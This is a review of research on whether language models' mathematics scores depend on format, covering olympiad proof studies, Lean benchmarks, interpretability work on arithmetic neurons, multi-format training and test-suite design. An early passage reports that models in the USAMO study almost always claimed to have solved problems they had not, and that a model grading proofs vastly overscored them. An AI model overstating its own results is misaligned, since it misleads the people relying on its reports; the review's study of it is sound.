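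In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave models the six problems of that contest within hours of their release and asked for full proofs. Former olympiad contestants graded four attempts at each problem out of 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. The study first appeared in March 2025, and a later version included newer models. Of the 11 models in that version, a May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 did best with 12.6 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven each averaged 2 points or fewer, less than 5% of the maximum.

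No model averaged more than 0.3 points on the problem about k. In one attempt, the model QwQ concluded that the solutions were the even numbers but boxed only 2, because it assumed that a boxed answer was required and that the smallest solution was expected. All four of its attempts scored zero. Other models skipped essential steps as "trivial" or checked small cases and asserted that the pattern continued. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. They also graded the proofs inaccurately. o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions an average total of 23.8 points, while the human graders gave them 1.2.

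These scores were much lower than the same generation of models got on AIME, but the proof requirement doesn't explain the whole difference. USAMO problems are also harder, since students qualify for the contest partly through AIME.

### Answers and proofs at olympiad level

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a benchmark at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that require proofs. Half of the proof problems are "basic" and half are "advanced". Human experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7.

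| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 scored 46 points lower on advanced proofs than on short-answer problems, but only 7 points lower on basic proofs. Gemini Deep Think scored 9 points higher on basic proofs than on short-answer problems. These differences don't isolate the effect of format, because the three sets contain different problems of different difficulty. Comparing two models on the same sets is more informative. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 by 7.5 points on short-answer problems but trailed it by 12 points on basic proofs, which suggests that the model that is better at finding answers isn't always better at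 proving things. This reversal is uncertain, though, because there are only 30 basic proof problems.

One of the short-answer problems began as a request to prove that a certain angle in a triangle is 45°. Luong and colleagues renamed the points and asked for a third of the angle instead. A solver can choose a convenient triangle, calculate the angle numerically and answer 15 without proving anything. Comparing results on the two versions would have isolated the effect of asking for a proof, but Luong and colleagues did not report results for both.

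Another way to isolate the gap between answers and reasoning is to grade both in the same response. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that did this and found answers correct about 16 percentage points more often than the reasoning. In that work the gap grew with model size, but in the 2026 paper it shrank for the largest and best models.

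### Proofs by late 2026

The strongest models can now write correct proofs of unpublished results. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects research problems whose solutions are known only to the people who submitted them. In the June 2026 round, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of ten problems and the best system solved six or seven (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). The counts are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with small, fixable flaws, and some proofs were borderline.

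In the October round, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems (First Proof, 2026). ProofCouncil, a system that combines several models, solved nine, and at least one system solved each problem. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. The referees in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scored exposition and credit to earlier work separately from correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Inadequate citations would not matter in a final answer or a Lean proof.

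Requiring a proof in Lean makes the task harder in a different way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Larger budgets and repeated attempts brought Astra's total to five.

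Part of the difficulty comes from Lean itself. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page written proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the written proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model may therefore score low on such a benchmark because it couldn't find a proof or because formalizing one would have taken too much work.

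By 29 October, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by a large release of AI proofs from OpenAI that month. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Lean can't check whether its statements match the original problems, and at that point nobody had confirmed that they did. By early December, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their Lean proof passed its checks in under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Math*.

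These results rule out any general claim that language models can find answers but can't prove theorems. They don't measure how much worse a given model does when it has to give a proof instead of just an answer, because that would require testing the model on the same problems in both forms.

### One random walk in three formats

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *MathAdv*. They collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields and adapted as many as they could to each of several tasks.

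| Task | Problems | What the model has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | 298 | A proof that Lean accepts |
| Direct answer | 81 | A value or formula |
| Multiple choice | 293 | The letter of the most useful theorem or idea |
| Reformulated theorem | 30 | A proof of a differently stated version |

One of the problems concerns a random walk that starts at 0. Each step is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, where p is not ½. The walk stops when it first reaches a negative integer a or a positive integer b. If r = (1 − p)/p, the average number of steps is

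(a(1 − rᵇ) + b(rᵃ − 1)) / ((rᵃ − rᵇ)(2p − 1))

| Format | What the model receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The problem and the formula | A proof of the formula |
| Direct answer | The problem without the formula | The formula |
| Multiple choice | The problem and five theorems or concepts | The optional stopping theorem |

A solver can find the formula in three steps. First, the average of r raised to the walk's position doesn't change from one step to the next, because pr + (1 − p)/r = 1. It starts at 1, so it should still be 1 when the walk stops, and this gives the probability of stopping at b:

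q = (rᵃ − 1) / (rᵃ − rᵇ)

Second, the walk moves by 2p − 1 per step on average, so its average final position should be 2p − 1 times the average number of steps. Third, the average final position is also a(1 − q) + bq, and dividing this by 2p − 1 gives the formula.

The first two steps of the argument take facts that hold after a fixed number of moves in the walk and apply them at a random stopping time. The optional stopping theorem allows this only under certain conditions, and a proof has to show that they hold here, for example by showing that the average stopping time is finite. A model can get full marks for a direct answer without checking these conditions. The multiple-choice question requires even less, because the model only has to associate a walk that stops at a boundary with a theorem about stopping. One of the wrong options, on arrival times in Poisson processes, is easy to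 rule out.

A Lean proof needs the whole argument and the right names and commands from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Results differ greatly between the tasks.

| Model | Multiple choice | Direct answer | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.88% | 64.2% | 10.62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.00% | 66.7% | 5.31% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 Base | 53.08% | 25.9% | 1.25% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 RL | 33.90% | 37.0% | 11.25% |
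| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 21.23% | 4.9% | 10.62% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models can often solve a problem but struggle to express the solution in Lean. GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT, a model trained to write Lean proofs, have the same Lean score but very different scores on everything else, so they would look equally capable if Lean were the only test.

Goedel-Prover-SFT's other scores are probably poor measures of its mathematical knowledge. With five options, as in the random-walk question, guessing would score about 20%, so the model appears to do no better than chance on multiple choice. In the direct-answer format, it solved four problems out of 81. Its narrow training may have made it stop following instructions to choose a letter or box a formula. Results from the two DeepSeek-Prover models support this explanation. The RL version, which had more training on proofs, scored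 10 points higher than the base version in Lean but 19 points lower on multiple choice.

### How much of the gap comes from the format

GPT-5.4's direct-answer score is 54 points above its Lean score, but the two scores cover different sets of problems. Calculus makes up 25 of the 81 direct-answer problems (31%) but only about 8% of the Lean set, and logic and real analysis have no direct-answer problems. This difference in fields doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5.4's overall Lean accuracy falls slightly, to 8.7%, when its accuracy in each field is weighted by the number of direct-answer problems in that field. Within a field, though, problems with a formula to compute may be easier than those without one. To settle this, the researchers would have to report how many of the 81 problems each model answered correctly but failed to prove.

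The multiple-choice score is even less comparable, because identifying a useful theorem is only the start of a solution. The drop from 82.88% to 10.62% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 solved most of the problems but couldn't write up the proofs. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues gave four models the correct multiple-choice answer as a hint before they wrote a Lean proof. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 did better with the hint, so part of their difficulty had been knowing which theorem to use. Two versions of Goedel-Prover did worse with it, perhaps because it made the prompt unlike those they were trained on.

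The Lean percentages also don't fit the 298 formalized problems, because the paper apparently counted 22 reformulated theorems along with them. GPT-5.4's 10.62% would be 31.6 problems out of 298, but it is exactly 34 out of 320, the total used in the paper's tables by field. Those tables list 54 probability theorems, which would be the 38 original probability problems plus the benchmark's 16 reformulated ones. The gap would barely change without the reformulated theorems, since GPT-5.4 would score at most 11.4% on the originals alone.

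The conditions of the Lean test matter more. GPT-5.4 had 32 attempts at each theorem, compared with up to five at each direct answer, which should have helped its Lean score. But in the main test it received no error messages from Lean, and each attempt was limited to 8,192 tokens. Many failed proofs had a sensible plan but got a detail wrong, such as citing a lemma that doesn't exist or using a command for linear arithmetic on a question about divisibility.

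When Yuan and colleagues returned the error messages to GPT-5.4 for up to three rounds, without increasing the total number of attempts, its accuracy rose from 9.06% to 13.75%, or from 29 theorems to 44. The feedback mostly helped the model fix small errors in the code, and was less useful when the plan was wrong or incomplete.

They also ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, an agent that can search the library, inspect files and use feedback from Lean. Codex, which had just one attempt per theorem, proved 45 of the 320 theorems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.4 alone. Its 45 included 21 that GPT-5.4 alone had missed, so it must also have missed ten that GPT-5.4 alone had proved. Between them, the two setups proved 55, or 17%. The test setup therefore accounts for some of the gap between GPT-5.4's answers and its proofs, but most of the gap remains even with feedback.

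### Thirty reformulated theorems

The reformulated problems state the theorem differently but keep the task the same. Lean proofs suit this comparison because a model can't succeed by habitually answering "true" or "false", as it could in *FormInv*. The relevant results are the theorems that a model proved in only one of the two versions.

Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six theorems only in the original version and none only in the reformulated version. If reformulation made no difference, each of these six would have been equally likely to be proved in either version alone, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 2 × (½)⁶, or about 0.031.

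| Model | Proved only the original | Proved only the reformulation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4 | 2 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.4's result is not evidence of an effect. Goedel-Prover-V2's is suggestive, but it is the most extreme of 14 models and would not remain significant after correcting for 14 tests. Yuan and colleagues point out that 11 of the 14 models did better on the originals and none did better on the reformulations. But all the models attempted the same theorems, and six of them have the same four-to-two split, so a few reformulations that are harder than their originals could produce the whole pattern.

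The paper's own example seems to be one of these. The original theorem takes the points (0,0), (2,0) and (0,1) and considers every weighted average

λ₁(0,0) + λ₂(2,0) + λ₃(0,1)

with weights that are nonnegative and add up to 1. The task is to prove that these averages fill the triangle given by x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x/2 + y ≤ 1. This takes little more than reading off the weights, which are λ₂ = x/2, λ₃ = y and λ₁ = 1 − x/2 − y.

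The reformulated version asks for a proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. One proof uses an additional lemma, which the solver has to know or prove, that the smallest convex set containing some points consists of their weighted averages. The solver can instead show directly that the triangle is convex and that every convex set containing the three points contains the triangle. A model that proves only the original version may be missing the lemma, so its failure on the reformulated version isn't clear evidence that it depends on familiar wording.

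### The same exercises with different definitions

Lean statements can also differ in the definitions they use. Nearly all Lean benchmarks use Mathlib's definitions, and so does most of the training data for models that write proofs. Terence Tao's Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* instead builds many concepts from scratch, including the natural numbers. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from the companion and adds a Mathlib version of each.

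GPT-5.1 drafted and checked the translations, but human reviewers found and corrected problems in 33 of the 150. Some exercises have no exact equivalent in Mathlib, so the reviewers accepted slight differences if the purpose and the method of proof stayed the same. The specialized provers in the table had 128 attempts at each exercise, and the three general models at the bottom had eight.

| Model | Mathlib definitions | Tao's definitions | Gap in points |
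|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 72.7% | 49.3% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 70.7% | 37.3% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 69.3% | 41.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 50.0% | 22.0% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 47.3% | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.7% | 46.0% | 14.7 |

The format gap on these matched exercises is large for every model. It almost disappears on the 35 exercises that need none of Tao's own definitions, where the provers averaged 68% with Mathlib and 67% with Tao's version. On the 34 exercises that need at least ten of his definitions, they averaged 53% with Mathlib and 6% with Tao's version. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the mathematics isn't harder in Tao's version and that the models generalize poorly to unfamiliar definitions.

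The unfamiliar definitions do add work, however. In one exercise, the model must prove that if a property holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, and it holds for n, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. In Mathlib, the model can use existing lemmas about addition and order. In Tao's version, addition is defined by recursion and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, so the model has to prove the basic facts itself. A reader of the textbook could cite earlier results, but the prompts included only the material needed for the statement to compile. Adding the useful earlier lemmas to the prompts would show how much of the gap comes from having to prove them again.

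Mathlib's version isn't always the easier one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the squeeze theorem with Tao's definitions but not with Mathlib's. The theorem says that a function trapped between two others with the same limit has that limit too. Tao defines limits by explicit distances, as most textbooks do, while Mathlib uses a more abstract concept called a filter. The model succeeded in two of 128 attempts with Tao's definitions and in none with Mathlib's, so the difference could easily be luck.

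General models lost fewer points than most of the specialized provers when Tao's definitions replaced Mathlib's. GPT-5.1, which had a sixteenth as many attempts, was 8 points behind Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with Mathlib's definitions and almost 3 points ahead with Tao's. A mathematician whose project introduces its own definitions could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on a Mathlib benchmark, even though Lean had checked every proof counted in the score.

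## Evidence from inside the models and from training on several formats

A model that solves 45 + 27 in symbols but gets it wrong in a story problem may have a single addition skill that it fails to use on the story. Or it may have learned addition separately for symbols and for stories. Either would produce the same scores. Hao and colleagues looked for the causes of such failures in the wording of models' solutions. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, or train it on several formats and see what changes.

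### What the two hypotheses predict

Under the one-skill hypothesis, the same parts of the model do the calculation in every format, and failures come from the steps around it, such as getting the numbers out of a story or writing the result in the required form. Under the many-skills hypothesis, the model uses separate parts to do the calculation in each format.

| Test | If there is one skill | If there are many |
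|---|---|---|
| Find the parts that matter in each format | Mostly the same parts | Mostly different parts |
| Disable the parts found with one format | Every format suffers | Mainly that format suffers |
| Teach a new calculation in one format | Other formats improve too | Other formats stay the same |

These are extremes, and a model could share some parts across formats and not others. If the model uses one skill for every format, a score in one format can be good evidence of that skill, and a gap between formats shows that the model has trouble using the skill in some of them. If it has a separate skill for each format, the score is evidence only about the format tested.

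### The same sums as symbols, code and stories

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for the parts that do arithmetic in three Llama 3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each problem was one operation on two whole numbers, presented as symbols, Python code or a word problem, and the model had to answer immediately. These models represent every whole number up to 999 as one token, so the researchers could examine the single step that produces the answer. Format affected accuracy. The largest model solved 96.9% of the multiplications in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as word problems.

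A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each with thousands of neurons. A neuron's activation is a number that measures how strongly it responds. The researchers first trained a simple classifier on each layer to read the answer from the model's internal state. In the largest model, the classifier first got more than half the answers right at layer 19 in all three formats. The researchers limited the rest of the search to layers 16 and up.

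They then ranked the neurons separately for each format, using sums that the model had solved. For each neuron, they swapped in its activation from a different sum and measured how far the model moved away from the right answer. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they first used a faster approximation to pick 2,000 candidates per layer. They kept the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats. For addition, the largest model had 784 such neurons, about 0.3% of the neurons in those layers.

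To test whether the model relies on the shared neurons for arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues held all the other neurons in the later layers at their average activations. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer left working, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right answer in addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more neurons. When the researchers disabled only the shared neurons, that preference quickly collapsed, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

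These results suggest that the model uses the same skill across formats for the last stage of a simple sum. They don't cover the earlier stages, because the first half of the model and the attention mechanism, which moves information between words, kept working normally. The model could still find the numbers and choose the operation differently depending on the format. The answer was also a numeral in every format, so some of the shared neurons may only help to write numerals.

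Naganna and colleagues examined arithmetic problems that the model solved in code or in a story but failed in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that the formats share a circuit rather than each having its own, and that the failures come mostly from that circuit's state.

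That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The classifiers showed that the state of a successful run already contains the answer in these layers, so the copied activations may simply give 72 to a model that was about to write 71. The repair shows that the same neurons can express an answer in either format, but not that the failed run could have calculated it. All the reported transfers also copy activations into runs on symbolic problems. For benchmarks, a more useful test would copy activations from a solved equation to repair a failed run on a story problem.

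Naganna and colleagues also checked whether the shared neurons have the same role in each format. Earlier work had found that such neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. The researchers labelled each shared neuron by the kinds of pattern it responded to. In the largest model, 54% of the addition neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, compared with 5% by chance. For the other operations, 20% to 25% did, compared with 1% to 2% by chance. The neurons' roles are clearly related across formats, but for operations other than addition, most neurons don't have identical roles in all three. In the smallest model, only 8% of the subtraction neurons matched exactly.

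### Separate regions for equations and stories

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They recorded the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at the end of each text, then trained a classifier to separate ordinary language from arithmetic. In every layer after the input, it classified all unseen texts correctly. Classifiers also perfectly separated equations in digits from the same equations in words. Word problems from GSM8K fell on the language side and formed their own cluster. Kisako and colleagues suggested that models have many arithmetic regions for different formats.

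But a classifier of this kind needs only one consistent difference. A model could store the fact that a text is a story in one part of its state and the numbers in another, then add the numbers with the same neurons it would use for another format. Kisako and colleagues also recorded the model's state before it had written any of the several steps a GSM8K problem takes, so much of the calculation may not have started. They acknowledge that they did not intervene in the models to test what the regions do.

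The two studies' observations are therefore compatible. Models keep track of the format, and some of the same neurons produce the answer in each format. The studies' conclusions differ on whether separate regions mean that the model does the arithmetic separately for each format. The interventions are better evidence on that point, at least for short sums.

The same three researchers later ran their own interventions in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026). For each of ten tasks, they found the 2.5% of a model's internal connections that mattered most. They then ran every task with only those connections working normally, while the rest carried activity from a different question. A score of 1 means the model kept its full preference for the right answer, and 0 means it kept none. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B.

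| Connections found with | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Word problems | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Spelling out a formula | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.13 |

On sums written in words, the connections found with digits work almost as well as those found with words. The answers here also differ in form (27 and "twenty-seven"), so the overlap can't come only from writing numerals. This is good evidence against separate arithmetic for digits and number words.

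The evidence is weaker for word problems. Connections found by having a model spell out a formula, which requires no calculation, do nearly as well on word problems as those found with sums, so much of what the tasks share may be the handling of numbers and symbols. Qwen3-8B also solved only 36.8% of the word problems, because it had to answer without writing out its working, and the test scored only the first token of each answer. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the connections found with digits scored 0.29 on word problems, compared with 0.62 for those found with word problems.

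### When number words fail to reach the skill

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, studied failures as well as successes. They gave 13 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, 2,000 additions and subtractions in numerals and in the number words of three languages. For each format, they found the 1% of neurons with the most influence on the model's own answer, right or wrong. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of equal size have an overlap of J, the share of each set that also belongs to the other is 2J/(1 + J), which gives the last column.

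| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numerals | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random sets would have about 1% of their neurons in common, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most of the influential neurons still differ. Models with more overlap did better on the English sums (r = 0.75). A given model was also more often right on sums that activated the numeral neurons more strongly. It almost always failed when a sum barely activated those neurons, and it could still fail for other reasons when they were active.

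This is roughly what the one-skill hypothesis predicts if number words often fail to activate the skill. It also helps explain why the low overlap differs from the results of Naganna and colleagues, who searched for neurons only on sums that the model had solved. But a model that is guessing will probably have unusual internal activity whatever made it guess, so the correlation doesn't prove that not using the numeral neurons caused the failures. A much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty just before answering, predicted failure about as well in English and better in Spanish and Italian.

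None of these models is large by current standards, and all of them had to answer without showing any working. A stronger model that can reason before answering could convert the words to numerals and then add them, so any differences in its accuracy between formats would probably have other causes, which these experiments can't reveal.

### Matched questions in four formats

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of training on several formats. The researchers started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA and the Chinese sets C-Eval and CMMLU). Four language models screened out questions that depend on their options, such as "which of the following is false". For each remaining question, one model wrote new versions, two others reviewed them,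 and the fourth settled disagreements. This left 11,842 questions, each in four formats with three wordings per format.

One example in their instructions describes an economy with output of 1,000, consumption of 700, government spending of 150 and investment of 200, so net exports are −50. The multiple-choice version offers four values, the true-or-false version asks whether −50 is correct, the fill-in version leaves a blank for the value, and the open version asks what net exports are. Human reviewers found that 98% of a sample of rewrites kept the meaning and 92% kept the answer, so even a perfect model would probably lose some marks.

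A model counts as solving a question in a given format if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. The researchers report the share of questions solved in at least one format (pass@4), the share solved in all four (pass⁴, a version of all-forms accuracy), and the second divided by the first, which they call cross-format robustness.

The first measure is easy to inflate. On three true-or-false wordings, a model that guesses blindly has a 50% chance of getting at least two right. With four options, its chance on multiple choice is 10/64, or 16%. It would therefore solve

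1 − 0.50 × 0.84 = 58%

of the questions in at least one format without knowing anything. The share solved in all four formats is more informative, because guessing rarely produces a correct open answer.

The researchers trained on 9,476 of the questions and tested on the other 2,366. In the table, "mixed" means that a random 30% of the training questions appeared in all four formats and the rest only as multiple choice. The multiple-choice-only training used the same number of examples.

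| Model and training | At least one format | All four formats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, before | 76.7% | 12.1% | 15.8% |
| GLM4-9B, multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| GLM4-9B, mixed | 90.4% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| GLM4-9B, all four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 67.1% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all four formats | 90.1% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| GLM4-32B, before | 89.9% | 26.0% | 28.9% |
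| GLM4-32B, all four formats | 93.3% | 31.1% | 33.3% |

Training on several formats clearly helped, and extra practice alone doesn't explain the gain, because the multiple-choice training didn't change the share of questions solved in all four formats. Part of the improvement came from higher accuracy in each format. GLM4-9B's open-answer accuracy, for example, rose from 26.6% to 34.2%. But the model also became more consistent. Of the questions it solved in open form, it solved 45% in all four formats before training and 57% after. Even in the best result, most questions remained unsolved in at least one format, and the 32-billion-parameter model was more consistent before this training than the smaller model was after it.

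Liu and colleagues don't break down their questions or results by subject, so the share of mathematics questions is unknown. Some of the benchmarks include mathematics, but GPQA covers only biology, physics and chemistry. The gains may not apply to mathematics at all.

The main test also used the same four formats as the training, so it can't show whether the gains carry over to a new format. Partial evidence comes from the model trained only on multiple choice, which gained 5.5 points on multiple choice and nothing on open questions, and lost 2 points on fill-in questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems in three of the same formats, training on all four formats raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points.

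### Learning a format without learning more mathematics

Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, did test formats left out of training. With their best training data, a model gained 25.2 points in formats it had trained on and 7.4 points in formats it hadn't. They also trained models on single tasks in one of four output formats. In 20 of the 70 cases with a gain of at least 10 points, less than a fifth of the gain carried over to the other formats. Most of the tasks were not mathematical.

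Part of this apparent support for the many-skills hypothesis has a simpler explanation. Before any training, changing only the output format moved the model's accuracy by an average of 22.5 points. If a model starts out poor at a format, much of its gain may come from learning to answer in that format, which doesn't help it with others. Training can also teach a habit that lowers accuracy. On GSM8K with a limit of 192 tokens, one model rose from 1% to 14% after training. With a limit of 768 tokens, the trained model scored 14.5%, below the untrained model's 24%, because it had learned to answer briefly.

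Marking software can also exaggerate gains. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. Standard marking software reported an average gain of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. A program that also recognised answers outside the expected answer box found a gain of only 4.0 points in the same responses, so 82% of the reported gain came from where the models wrote their answers. Almost none of the gain came from this in a 32-billion-parameter model with different training. The results of Liu and colleagues are less affected by this problem, because a panel of language models read the open and fill-in answers, and the automatic marks agreed with human marks on 95% of a sample.

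Learning a format can still give a model better access to what it knows. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models practised giving wrong answers to certain forms of question about capital cities, then read statements about other capitals. The practice substantially improved their recall of the new capitals when questions came in those forms. It can't have taught them the new facts, so it must have taught them how to use those facts to answer questions. The gains from multi-format training could have the same source, which would fit the idea that a model has one body of knowledge it can access in several ways.

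Models can also become more consistent without any multi-format data. In *Beyond Compression*, training Qwen3-8B on about 90,000 worked solutions halved the share of solvable problems that it failed in at least one paraphrase, from 40% to 20%. But paraphrases change only the wording. A clearer test of the two hypotheses would be to train a model on new mathematics in some formats and then evaluate it in a format it had never been trained on.

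## How to build and score a test suite with several formats

An evaluator who wants to test models in several formats should first state the ability that the score will stand for, specifically enough to settle which formats belong in the suite. For example, "This model can solve school problems about speed, distance and time, however a teacher phrases them" covers rewordings and new stories but not Lean proofs. "This model is good at mathematics" is too vague to determine which formats to include.

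### Sorting the formats

The evaluator then lists the formats that should not change the score of a model with this ability and, separately, those that could. If a model can solve speed problems, new names or a different sentence order should not change its score. Answer options could raise the score and unfamiliar notation could lower it, even if the ability is real.

An average makes sense only over formats that should not affect performance. Messing averages over several versions of a prompt only if they share the same task, question content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. By that standard, a story and its multiple-choice version need separate scores. The evaluator should also decide which formats to average and which to score separately before seeing any results. Otherwise, the evaluator could too easily dismiss a format as unfair because a favored model did badly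 on it.

### Writing and checking the variants

A program that fills in a template can calculate each new answer, but its wording hardly varies. A language model writes more varied text but makes more mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write the variants for MathCheck, presented in *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?*, and had three graduate students check them. About 85% of the variants passed. Language models also tend to produce near-copies, so Faghih and colleagues discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.

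Every variant then needs an equivalence check, which confirms that the variant poses the problem and has the answer that its makers intended. Four kinds of check are in use.

| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computer algebra | Two expressions are equal | Errors in the words, and values at which an expression is undefined |
| Lean | Two formal statements are equivalent | Errors in translating between English and Lean |
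| Experts | A careful reader takes both versions the same way | Slips that a tired or generous reader passes over |
| Disagreement across models | The answer key for a variant is suspect | Errors that leave the expected answer unchanged |

Computer algebra programs usually simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1. But x + 1 = 2 has the solution x = 1, while (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 2 has no solution, because its left side is undefined at x = 1. A variant of a question could therefore pass an equivalence check by one of these programs and still have a different answer from the original.

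To show in Lean that two versions of a problem about an unknown speed v are equivalent, the evaluator has to prove that every v meets the conditions of one version exactly when it meets those of the other. Proving that the two theorems imply each other is not enough, because that holds for any two true theorems. Someone still has to confirm that the Lean conditions match the English sentences.

Experts can judge the wording, but they often disagree and can miss errors. When Thomas and Thomas had two people judge 30 rewordings, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47). Three experts reviewed ContextMATH and passed a drone problem whose wording excludes a value that the original allows. An expert would probably notice more of these errors by solving the variant without seeing the original or the answer key than by comparing the two texts.

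Comparing several models' answers cost under $10 in the audits by Thomas and Thomas. In a controlled test that included deliberately faulty rewordings, their method caught all eight errors that made a true statement false and flagged none of the correct rewordings, but it missed an error that left the expected answer the same.

A correct variant can still be harder than its original, so the evaluator should also compare the size of their numbers, the number of steps and the length of the text. In a template, each range should include the original's own numbers, which is not the case in GSM-Symbolic's template about Sophie. A stricter option is to keep only variants with the same answer as the original. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this to compare suites fairly, which left only 33 of 100 GSM-Symbolic questions.

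### Running the test and marking the answers

For a paired comparison, every model should receive every form of every item, each in a separate conversation so that the model can't copy an earlier answer.

Small suites also need repeated runs. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that its average score on the thirty problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 1.8 points with 16 runs, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. Turning off the randomness in a model's answers does not remove the need for repeated runs. Messing cites work in which accuracy still had a standard deviation of up to nine points with that setting, because of differences in the computing infrastructure.

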